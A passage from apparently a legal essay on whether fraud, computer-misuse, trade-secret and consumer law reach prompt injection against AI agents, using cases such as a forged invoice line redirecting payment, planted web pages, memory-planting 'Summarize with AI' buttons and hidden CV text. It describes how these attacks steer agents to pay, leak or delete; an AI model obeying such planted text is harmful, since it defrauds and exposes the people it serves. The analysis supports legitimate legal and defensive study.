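2. The representation is untrue or misleading, and the fraudster knows that it is or might be. The same test would catch someone who claims a manager's approval with no idea whether the manager gave it.
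3. The fraudster has made the representation to a person or a system. A firm's email system receives and conveys communications, so sending the invoice is enough. White lettering on a white page makes no difference.
4. The fraudster acted dishonestly, which a jury judges by the standards of ordinary people.
5. The fraudster intended to gain money, or cause a loss, by making the representation.

All five elements are easy to establish here. The offence is complete once the email is in the system, so a fraudster whose false statement the agent reports and ignores is as guilty as one who gets paid. The offence is wider than the traditional philosophical definition of deception, which requires an actual false belief.

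A fraudster who only swaps the account number, without adding an instruction, also commits fraud, because printing a number in the payment details implies that it belongs to the supplier.

#### A bare order

An order can imply a representation even though the order itself isn't true or false. In Williams, a case the Law Commission describes, a schoolboy bought obsolete Yugoslav banknotes for £7 and took them to a bureau de change. He asked something like "Will you change these notes?" and received more than £100. The Court of Appeal thought he had impliedly represented that he believed the notes were valid. The Law Commission was less sure, because he had arguably only failed to mention a relevant fact.

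An order to pay can imply a fact, just as a question about banknotes can. Conduct can also imply a claim of authority. In the Home Office's card example, a customer who silently hands over a card represents that they have authority to use it. By the same reasoning, an order printed on a supplier's invoice implies that it comes from the supplier. An order that imitates a system message implies that it comes from the developer, even if it imitates only the formatting.

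Whether an instruction implies a false representation depends on the setting. A thief who orders the agent to pay and admits having no connection with the supplier makes no false representation, so section 2 does not cover the order even if the agent obeys. Section 2 probably doesn't cover an unreadable string of characters found by automated search either, because such a string represents nothing.

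Other charges might fit, most naturally theft, and the High Court accepted a theft charge in Holmes. But bank transfers can complicate property charges. In Preddy (1996), a mortgage fraud case, the House of Lords held that the credit in a fraudster's account was a new asset that had never belonged to the lender. Parliament then created an offence to fill that gap, but the offence required deception, and the 2006 Act replaced it.

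If two people planned the open order together, prosecutors could consider conspiracy to defraud. This old offence needs no deception, but a thief who did the same thing alone could not commit it. The government kept it in 2006 against the Law Commission's advice. Anyone who uses an open order to get a paid service for nothing might commit an offence under section 11 of the Fraud Act, which requires a dishonest act but no falsehood. Whether planting the order is also unauthorised access to a computer is a separate question.

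#### A web page left for any agent

Unlike an email, the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found had no addressee. It was a web page that an agent might find when looking up an error message. A defendant could argue that putting text on one's own site does not "submit" it to anyone, and that the agent fetched it.

That argument looks weak. The Home Office lists posting on a website as one way to make a representation, and its example of phishing (mass emails that pose as a bank's) shows that the offender need not target a particular victim. A web server is a system that conveys communications. The scammers also filled their page with search terms so that agents would find it, so it is hard to call them passive.

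The defence would have a slightly stronger case if only software could read the false claim. The prosecution would then depend entirely on section 2(5), under which a representation "may be regarded as made", and the Home Office's notes are not part of the Act. But the subsection exists to cover false statements that never reach a human being.

Lack of intent is a better defence for some site owners. Google found many injections that looked like pranks or experiments. Someone who plants a false claim to see what happens may not intend any gain or loss, although a false claim written to make agents delete a company's files might be meant to cause a loss.

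#### Leaks and deletions

Section 2 of the Fraud Act protects only money and property, because section 5 limits "gain" and "loss" to these. The Law Commission reported that courts had held confidential information not to be property under the Theft Act 1968. The Fraud Act largely follows that Act's definition, so tricking an agent into forwarding private emails is not necessarily fraud. It becomes fraud if the attacker wants the emails to get somebody's money, as phishers do. Deleting files with no financial aim is difficult to prosecute under section 2 for the same reason.

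#### Keeping and sharing attack texts

Possessing a saved attack text can be an offence before anyone uses it. Section 6 covers possessing an article for use in fraud, with a maximum of five years in prison, and section 7 covers making or supplying one, with a maximum of ten. "Article" includes data in electronic form. The Home Office's examples include files of draft letters for advance-fee scams, and a file of forged invoice lines is closely similar.

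Under section 7, a person commits an offence by supplying an article "knowing that it is designed or adapted for use" in fraud. Taken literally, this could cover a security researcher who sends a colleague a payment scam collected from a live website. Investigative journalists raised a similar worry about the proposed fraud offence. The Law Commission answered that the dishonesty requirement and prosecutors' duty to consider the public interest protected them. Section 7 doesn't mention dishonesty, so only the public interest duty clearly protects researchers.

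### Objections to using the Fraud Act

Section 2(5) covers systems that respond to communications, and that description fits an agent better than it fits a simple device such as a parking meter. One objection is that Parliament had card readers in mind, which follow fixed rules, whereas an agent interprets language and may respond differently on each run. But section 2(5) has no condition about how the system works.

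The word "misleading" is more of a problem than "untrue", because whether a statement is misleading depends on who reads it. *The Fraud Act 2006* (2007) criticises the Act for leaving key terms such as "false" undefined. Suppose a seller writes a literally accurate product page that would mislead no human but reliably misleads one model. The seller may be guilty if the court asks how the intended reader would understand the page, but not if it asks how an ordinary person would. The intended-reader test seems better where the seller wrote the page for that model, since the offence already depends on what the defendant knew and intended.

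The prosecution must also show that the attacker intended to gain by making the false statement. An attacker may believe that an agent will obey any order and add the finance director's name only out of habit. A jury would usually infer the intent from the attacker's decision to include the falsehood, but that inference is weaker when the target is a model, which may accept even an absurd justification, as Ye and colleagues found.

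*The Fraud Act 2006* (2007) also objects that the Act made fraud a matter of conduct instead of results, so that the crime is complete much earlier. This is an advantage when prosecuting attacks on agents, because logs may be missing, the model may have changed by the time of the trial, and rerunning the attack may give a different outcome. These problems would not matter much if the text and its author's intentions were clear.

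The most serious objection comes from the Law Commission's screwdriver comparison. Two thieves can take the same $4,200 from the same agent, one by giving an open order and the other by posing as the finance director, and only the second commits fraud under section 2. This must seem arbitrary to the firm. A defender of the Act can reply that fraud is about lying and that other offences exist for other kinds of taking, but this reply is reasonable only if one of those offences covers the open order.

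### Getting the money back

A conviction does not necessarily repay the firm, but the firm could sue for deceit. It would have to show that the speaker made a false statement of fact, knew it was untrue or didn't care whether it was true, and intended someone to act on it. Unlike the criminal offence, deceit also requires that someone did act on it. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* takes these elements from Derry v Peek, an 1889 case.

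The High Court considered a lie told to a machine in Renault v Fleetpro (2007). Fleetpro ran a scheme that gave airline pilots a discount on new cars. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Fleetpro placed 217 orders in ten months, but only three were from people entitled to the discount. A sales executive printed the emailed orders, and his assistant typed the discount code into a computer. She was the "last human brain" to come into contact with the claim, and nobody at Renault UK assessed it after that.

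Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that a misrepresentation can be made to a machine acting for the claimant. The machine must be set up to process the false information differently from how it would have processed correct information. Like the behavioural test for false belief, this condition does not require the machine to have a mind.

An agent meets the condition less clearly than an order system does. Nobody wrote a rule that the agent must pay whenever an invoice gives a new bank account, and the same text might get it to pay in only a few runs. The firm could still show that the agent pays less often when it is given the account owner's identity, but this would take expert evidence, whereas Renault could point to a discount code.

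The judge also endorsed a 1914 ruling that a liar cannot argue in defence that the victim's own agent knew the truth. If this extends to software, a fraudster could not use as a defence a log showing that the AI agent flagged the request as suspicious and then paid anyway.

Renault still lost its claim for almost £700,000, because it had made a profit on every car and would not have sold those cars otherwise. The firm with the forged invoice would not have this problem, since it has lost $4,200 and still owes the supplier.

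### Other countries' solutions

Germany has a separate offence under section 263a of its Criminal Code. In the older English version in *German Computer Crime Law*, it covers anyone who damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing, with a view to an unlawful financial advantage. The methods include using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, and any other unauthorised interference. The forged account number is incorrect data. The thief's open order would have to count as unauthorised use or interference. That is less certain, because German courts have tended to interpret unauthorised use by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a human clerk.

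In Kennison v Daire (1986), the High Court of Australia considered whether a bank consents to a withdrawal when its cash machine pays out. A man closed his bank account, kept the card, and withdrew $200 from a machine that was offline and could not check whether the account existed. He argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to pay. The court upheld his conviction for larceny because the machine could not consent on the bank's behalf, and programming it in a way that made fraud easier was not consent. A firm that gives an AI agent a payment tool could similarly argue that it did not consent to payments a thief obtained by deceiving the agent.

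New South Wales has since gone further by defining deception, in section 192B of its Crimes Act, to include causing a computer to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. The definition requires no falsehood, so it fits the open order well. It also stretches the word "deception" in the way the Law Commission rejected as artificial.

United States wire fraud law resembles the English approach. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, punishes the use of electronic communications to carry out a "scheme or artifice to defraud" or to obtain money by false pretences. The Supreme Court held in Neder v United States (1999) that the falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision, but that prosecutors need not prove that the victim relied on it. The blog post *Defrauding a machine* (2007) makes a similar point about the older mail fraud law, from which the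 wording comes. An offender can commit mail fraud by posting the letter, even if the victim never reads it. The post reports finding no American cases, as of December 2007, on whether a machine can be defrauded. It suggests that wording of this kind may have made the question irrelevant in criminal trials, though civil claims could still raise it.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to make computer-related fraud an offence. The offence, which does not require a false statement, consists of causing someone to lose property by entering or altering computer data, or by interfering with a computer system, with the dishonest intention of gaining an economic benefit without right.

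The table applies each rule to the two thieves. The entries for the open order are interpretations of the wording, not decided cases.

| Law | Is a falsehood necessary? | Is a gain or loss necessary? | Order in the finance director's name | Open order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Fraud Act, section 2 | Yes | No, only the intention | Covered | Not covered |
| England, civil deceit | Yes | Yes, a loss | Covered if the lie worked | Not covered |
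| Germany, section 263a | Not always | Yes, a loss | Covered | Uncertain |
| New South Wales, fraud | No, if a computer responds | Yes | Covered | Probably covered |
| United States, wire fraud | Yes | No | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Budapest Convention, Article 8 | No | Yes, a loss | Covered | Probably covered |

Laws that don't require a falsehood cover the open order better, but they have to separate crime from ordinary business in some other way, using words such as "unauthorised" and "without right". For an agent, whether those words apply depends on what the user authorised, which is often unclear. A supplier who hides a truthful request for prompt payment has arguably caused a response without authority, yet few people would call that supplier a fraudster.

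### When programs make the contract

A buyer whose agent is tricked into a purchase will also want to cancel it. If the seller lied, the buyer can generally rely on the law of misrepresentation. If nobody lied but the buyer's program made a serious mistake, the outcome may depend on whether the seller knew about the mistake. When the seller is also using a program, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

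Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over automated trades in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price, in favor of B2C2's program. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other traders had been mistaken about the price.

The majority held that the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the relevant knowledge was what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set an extreme price in case the market data ran out, but he had not expected to trade with people who were mistaken about the price, so the court upheld the contracts. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning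 of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

The majority's approach is difficult to apply to language models. Their output varies between runs, and nobody decides in advance what prices or sentences they will produce. The relevant "programmer" could be the company that trained the model, the company that built the shopping agent, or the seller who typed a line of instructions into it.

Suppose a seller tells an AI model to write product descriptions that sell more kettles, and the model invents a laboratory test. The seller never reads the description, and another firm's agent buys 500 kettles because of it. The buyer could probably still cancel for misrepresentation, since even an innocent false statement can justify that. But if the description only caused the agent to confuse one kettle with another, the buyer would have to rely on mistake. Under the majority's test, a seller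 who had never looked at the page would be in a stronger position than one who had checked it. Lord Mance's test would remove that advantage, because it depends on what a reasonable seller would have realised on seeing the order.

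## Whether planting instructions counts as hacking

A thief who openly orders an agent to send money isn't lying, so England's main fraud offence does not cover the order. Computer misuse laws might cover it, because they depend on whether the thief had permission, not on whether he lied. The main such law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with people who break into computers.

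### Three offences in the American statute

Title 18, § 1030 of the U.S. Code contains three offences that an injection might fit. They apply to almost any business computer, because the statute protects every computer used in interstate commerce.

| Offence | What the attacker must do | Maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and so obtain information | One year, or five if the motive is financial gain, the access furthers another crime or civil wrong, or the information is worth over $5,000 |
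| (a)(4) | Do either of these knowingly and with intent to defraud, further the fraud by doing so, and obtain something of value | Five years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation | One year, or ten for certain harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year; longer for serious injury or death |

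A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information without being entitled to do so. For the forged invoice line, (a)(4) fits better than (a)(2) because the fraudster gets money rather than information, but both offences require access.

In Van Buren v United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts that the defendant, a Georgia police officer, searched for a licence plate on his department's system in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the system, but not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person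 "either can or cannot access a computer system", or an area within it. Someone who is allowed to access that system or area does not commit the offence by doing so for a bad reason.

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or written policy can make access unauthorized under the CFAA, or whether only a technical barrier can. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the Court's narrow reading of the statute but warned that the decision "doesn't answer everything".

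### When the attacker types the instruction

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that getting past a model's restrictions can be unauthorised access. He calls this prompt injection, though his examples are mostly jailbreaks, such as a user talking a chatbot into writing malicious code. His argument has five premises:

1. Someone who bypasses code that closes off part of a computer accesses that part without authorisation.
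2. A model's restrictions are code of this kind.
3. A prompt designed to get past the restrictions bypasses that code.
4. The forbidden output is information obtained from a computer, even if the model generates it on the spot.
5. Designing such a prompt is an intentional act.

Kilovaty supports this by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection attacks on databases. He cites Kerr's view that SQL injection is illegal and concludes that there is a strong case for treating prompt injection the same way.

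Premise 2 is the weakest. Kilovaty describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", but a model usually refuses because of its training, not because a separate program has checked the user's permissions. He acknowledges that it is hard to say whether a model's restrictions are a "real barrier" or a "speed bump", a distinction he takes from Kerr. He suggests that the law may need to focus more on the user's intent and on what the model produces. That might be a sensible reform, but it would move away from the gates test.

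The comparison with SQL injection also works less well for a chatbot. SQL injection can expose database records that the visitor has no right to see. A jailbreak usually produces new text from a model the user is allowed to query, so it is unclear what restricted part of the system the user has entered.

The argument is much stronger when an agent can reach protected records. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has a website where suppliers can ask an agent about their invoices. A fraudster logs in as an ordinary supplier, claims to be the finance director, and gets the agent to change the account number on another supplier's record. The fraudster has used the firm's computer directly and altered information they had no right to change. They have also bypassed an access control if the software normally restricts each supplier to their own record. A sentence asking the model to be careful, if that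 was the only protection, was closer to a hindrance than an access control.

### When the attacker plants the instruction

In the original invoice case, the fraudster never logs in to anything. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a 2026 article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that the access offences do not cover this kind of attack:

1. Under Van Buren, the access offences apply only to someone who goes through a closed gate.
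2. The attacker puts instructions in their own web page or message and goes through no gate.
3. The agent goes only through gates that its user's credentials open.
4. The agent cannot have the intention that the offence requires.

So nobody commits an access offence, even if the attack succeeds. Khanna wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorised system do something its user didn't approve.

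Premise 2 can be challenged by comparison with SQL injection. The attacker types into a form that anyone may use, and the website's own program, which has permission to query the database, fetches the records. If using an authorised program were a complete defence, SQL injection would be lawful too.

A prosecutor could also use 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general federal criminal provision that punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it directly. A fraudster who entered the firm's payment system with a stolen password would commit an access offence, so causing the agent to enter it might count as one too. The defence would reply that the bookkeeper had authorised the agent to use the system. The outcome would depend on whether the court considered the fraudster's lack of permission or the agent's permission.

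*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, 2024) examines different types of prompt injection separately under the Act. The invoice example supports that approach. A supplier who types into the firm's website uses the firm's computer, while someone who writes a web page may not know which firm's agent will read it. An emailed invoice is in between, because the fraudster sends data to the firm's mail server but by a route open to everyone.

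A stolen login is a much simpler case. Bush and Gray report in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that in August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens associated with Drift, an AI chat agent, to get customer data from more than 700 organisations. The attackers did not have to mislead the model, because the tokens gave them access.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Courts have begun to decide who is accessing a website when an agent enters it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the store, and Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

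Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had used Comet to enter customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, the user had accessed Amazon through the Assistant. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access.

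The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the court decided the case on who accessed the site, not on whether that access was authorised. The court therefore did not decide whether a user can authorise an agent to enter a site whose owner objects. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and whether a company with more control over its agent would be the one gaining access. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* suggests that the result could differ if the provider's own servers connected to the site.

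Nobody in the Perplexity case planted an instruction, but both sides in the invoice case could use the court's reasoning. A prosecutor could argue that if an agent is a tool, the person who takes control of it is using it. The fraudster's lawyer could reply that Perplexity also supplied instructions that the Assistant followed, and the court did not treat supplying them as access. The prosecutor's best answer would be that Perplexity's instructions carried out the user's request, whereas the fraudster's went against it.

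The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and alleged that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). In the latest decision, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

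### Damage without access

The offence in (a)(5)(A) does not require access, so it is no defence that the attacker bypassed no access barrier. But Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command", and whether an attacker knowingly causes a transmission to a protected computer if the result depends on an agent's decisions.

The first doubt seems weak, because a sentence in an invoice is information in any normal sense of the word. The second is more serious for a web page than for an email. Someone who emails an invoice to a firm knows they are transmitting it, whereas the author of a web page waits for an agent to fetch it.

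The Act's definition of damage is a bigger obstacle, because it covers only impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting files clearly qualifies. Copying private emails to a stranger leaves the originals intact, and a $4,200 payment to the wrong account leaves the firm's software working as before. A false note in an agent's memory might qualify, since it makes the stored data less reliable.

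The table applies the Act to these cases. The entries are interpretations of its wording, not decided cases.

| Attack | Delivery | Access offence | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden text from a chatbot | Typed in | Doubtful, though Kilovaty argues for it | No |
| A supplier gets the firm's agent to change another supplier's record | Typed in | Likely, if software had closed the record | Likely |
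| An invoice line causes a payment | Planted | Disputed | Unlikely |
| An invoice line causes a leak of emails | Planted | Disputed | Unlikely |
| An invoice line causes the agent to delete files | Planted | Disputed, and the attacker may obtain no information | Likely |
| An invoice line saves a false note in memory | Planted | Disputed | Arguable |

The firm could also sue the fraudster under the Act, but usually only if it had lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. The stolen $4,200 may not count towards the total, so the firm might have to spend $5,000 on the investigation before it could sue.

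### The British offence of unauthorised acts

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits planted instructions better. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do an act in relation to a computer, knowing the act is unauthorised, and intend it to impair the computer's operation, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. Recklessness about these effects is also enough. The act does not have to involve access, and causing an act to be done counts as doing it. An act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and does not have consent from someone who is.

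A firm that publishes an email address consents to receiving email, but only within limits. In Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon (2006), a teenager sent his former employer millions of emails. The High Court held that the employer's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a firm consents to receiving invoices but not to receiving instructions written to misdirect its AI agent.

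Section 3 still requires that the person intend to cause impairment or be reckless about causing it. An order to delete files would meet this condition, and so might a false note in the agent's memory, but an order to make a single payment might not. Section 1 could cover the payment instead. It applies to someone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Under the Act, running a program counts as access to it. A fraudster whose text gets an agent to run the payment software might therefore commit this offence without logging in.

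The maximum sentence is two years under section 1 and ten under section 3. Under section 2, the maximum for the section 1 offence rises to five years if the attacker intends to commit a serious further crime, such as theft. On this interpretation, the thief's open order would be as much an offence as an order forged in the finance director's name, because neither has the firm's consent.

### Trade secret claims

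If an agent leaks valuable information, the information's owner may be able to sue for theft of trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage but not reverse engineering.

In the leading example, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI medical information service, accused Doximity of using typed prompts to extract trade secrets from its system. Some of the prompts were plain questions, such as which model the service used, and one asked it to repeat its rules. Doximity answered that the information could not be secret because OpenEvidence's own complaint said any member of the public could easily get it. OpenEvidence then dropped the trade secret claim and relied on unauthorised access and business torts. According to Bush and Gray, the case is on hold for mediation, and no court has yet settled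 whether extracting secrets by prompt is misappropriation.

Bush and Gray, who are lawyers, think existing cases favour the owner of the secret. In a 1970 case, a court held that photographing an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from the air was improper, even though the photographers had not trespassed. In Compulife v Newman (2020), a court held that copying a public database with a bot could be improper because a person could not have collected so much data by hand. Neither court required the defendant to have bypassed a barrier to access.

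These cases don't clearly support OpenEvidence's original claim, since asking a public chatbot an honest question isn't a misrepresentation or especially devious. Falsely claiming to be the system's developer would be closer to misrepresentation. Planted instructions may give the owner an even stronger case. In the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs, the agent published information from private projects that the public could not have obtained by asking. If that information had included trade secrets, Doximity's answer would not have worked.

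### What the misled business owes

A business can be the victim of a crime even if it was careless. In Compulife, the court held that acquiring a secret can be improper even if the secret was weakly protected. But information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A firm that gives an agent wide access and lets it send anything out might therefore lose its trade secret claim, even though the attacker's conduct was just as wrong.

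The misled firm is unlikely to be guilty under the CFAA if its agent enters someone else's system, because the access offences require intent. On civil liability, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the business that deployed an agent had authorised what the agent did, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). PYMNTS also reports that, since January 2026, defendants in California that built, altered or used an AI system have been unable to escape liability by blaming the AI.

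Under the law of agency, a human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. By analogy, a request to summarise an invoice gives an agent no authority to pay it. This argument would help the firm against the fraudster, who knows that nobody approved the payment. It might not help against an honest shop that sold goods to a misled agent, because the shop could argue that the firm had presented the agent as authorised to buy.

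Customers could sue a firm for negligence if its agent leaked their data and the firm had not taken reasonable care. Khanna argues that businesses deploying agents should have an explicit duty to protect against indirect injection, with closer oversight of agents that can change files or run code. He cites as a precedent a 2003 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission and the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against SQL injection. This precedent is limited because a settlement is not a court ruling and the Commission's case concerned false claims about security.

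No known technique blocks every injection, so reasonable care cannot require that. Bush and Gray recommend limiting what a misled agent can do, for example by cutting off its access to sensitive data, its exposure to untrusted text or its means of sending data out. They also advise having a person review important decisions. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that precautions that seem reasonable now may look negligent once industry standards tighten.

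The firm can't use the CFAA to recover its losses from the company that supplied the agent, because the Act doesn't allow civil suits under it over negligently designed software. The firm would need a contract, product liability or ordinary negligence claim. A contract can settle which company pays, but it can't take away the rights of customers or regulators who never agreed to it. For example, if the agent leaks patient records covered by US health privacy law, the organisation responsible for them must report the breach, even if a criminal planted the instruction and the supplier has agreed to cover the cost.

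## Hidden instructions in adverts, court filings, papers and CVs

Some people hide text for AI readers for reasons other than stealing money or breaking into computers. Companies have done it to get recommended, job applicants to get interviews, and researchers to get good reviews. In July 2026, a man in Connecticut did it to win a court motion. The rules for such cases come from consumer protection, academic publishing and court procedure. Many of these rules depend on a text's likely effect on a reader, and their writers had a human reader in mind.

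### The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, said in a 1983 policy statement that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was misled.

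This standard also protects sellers. The policy statement gives the example of Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but an American bakery does not legally deceive anyone by using the name.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bases its test on an "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps essentially the same test. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or presents true information deceptively, and is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Judges decide this using their own judgement rather than by counting how many people a claim fools.

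If a seller targets a particular group, all three systems can judge the practice by its effect on a typical member of that group. Some rules apply regardless of the reader. The EU and UK ban certain practices outright, including fake reviews. The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

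### When only the agent reads the claim

Suppose a kettle seller cites an invented laboratory test in text that only software can read. A shopper who asks an agent to buy a reliable kettle never sees the claim.

If the agent repeats the false claim and the shopper approves the purchase, the seller has misled the shopper through the agent. If the agent buys without asking, no person holds the false belief. The EU and UK rules could still apply, because their wording requires only that false information be likely to change the consumer's decision, not that the consumer has read it. The seller would argue that the agent made the decision, but if an agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant, the decision belongs to the person using it. This interpretation of the rules is not settled law.

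True statements that mislead only models are harder. Suppose the page truthfully reports that a competitor's kettle came top in the test. A person can see from the layout which kettle won, but the extracted text loses the layout, and the agent credits the seller's own kettle. A court could assume any of three readers:

- **A person looking at the page.** This person is not misled, so the seller is safe. Sellers would know where they stood, but shoppers who use agents would lose protection against text written for those agents.
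- **The agent.** EU and UK law rule this out, because a consumer has to be a human being. It would also make the bakery answerable for any model that thinks its pastries are Danish.
- **A person who shops through an agent.** This fits the existing rule on target groups and keeps a human being as the one the law protects. The court would have to decide how far it is reasonable to rely on an agent.

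The last option seems best where the seller wrote the text for agents, for example by testing phrases on a model until one sold more kettles. A seller whose ordinary page happens to confuse one model is more like the bakery.

An agent can also detect a deception that a human reader would miss. In Williams v Gerber (2008), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim to proceed over a toddler snack whose packet pictured fruits that the snack didn't contain. The ingredient list was accurate, but the court did not expect reasonable consumers to check the picture against the small print. An agent that receives the whole label as text would probably notice the difference.

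None of this helps the firm with the forged invoice in Europe, where a business that pays its suppliers is not a consumer.

### The deception ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques meet three conditions. They must have the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to.

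The ban doesn't cover text aimed at an AI system as such, because a line of white text on a web page is not an AI system and the model it misdirects is not a person.

Some attacks come closer to meeting the conditions. If a seller uses an AI system to write descriptions that sway shopping agents, the attack does involve the use of an AI system, and a court might accept that the seller had distorted the shopper's decision. But overpaying for a kettle would hardly count as significant harm. A stranger's text that makes an assistant recommend a ruinous investment could meet the harm condition, but it is unclear who is "using" the system to deceive, because the stranger doesn't run the assistant and the company that does had no such purpose.

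Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, it may not be possible to presume that that company intended to distort behaviour if the cause lay outside the system and beyond the company's control. The recital describes such causes as ones the company could not reasonably foresee. Prompt injection is now easy to foresee, so a company that took no precautions could not rely on this passage with much confidence.

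Article 15 of the Act will require companies that build high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications, to make them resistant to outsiders who try to alter their outputs. The Act puts this duty on the maker of the CV screener and none on the applicant who hides the text.

### Buttons that plant a preference

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 real companies, in industries including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The prompts were in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, which open the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of marketing copy.

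The link delivers this text as the user's own message, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as what the user wants. If the assistant saves the note, it has a false belief about where the note came from, even if the note's claims about the company are all true. This is direct injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition.

Consumer law fits this case much better than it fits the hidden kettle claim, because the button misleads a person. Its label mentions only a summary, not the lasting change to the assistant's memory. A careful user could find the full prompt by hovering over the link, but a reasonable consumer probably doesn't inspect the address behind every button.

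The buttons' effect is unknown. Microsoft counted prompts, but not clicks or saved notes, and reports that in several cases the technique no longer worked in its own Copilot. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are free, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

### Hidden text in CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could extract but people could not see. Its detector first used fixed rules to find tiny, camouflaged or otherwise invisible text, then asked GPT-5 whether that text looked like deliberate manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

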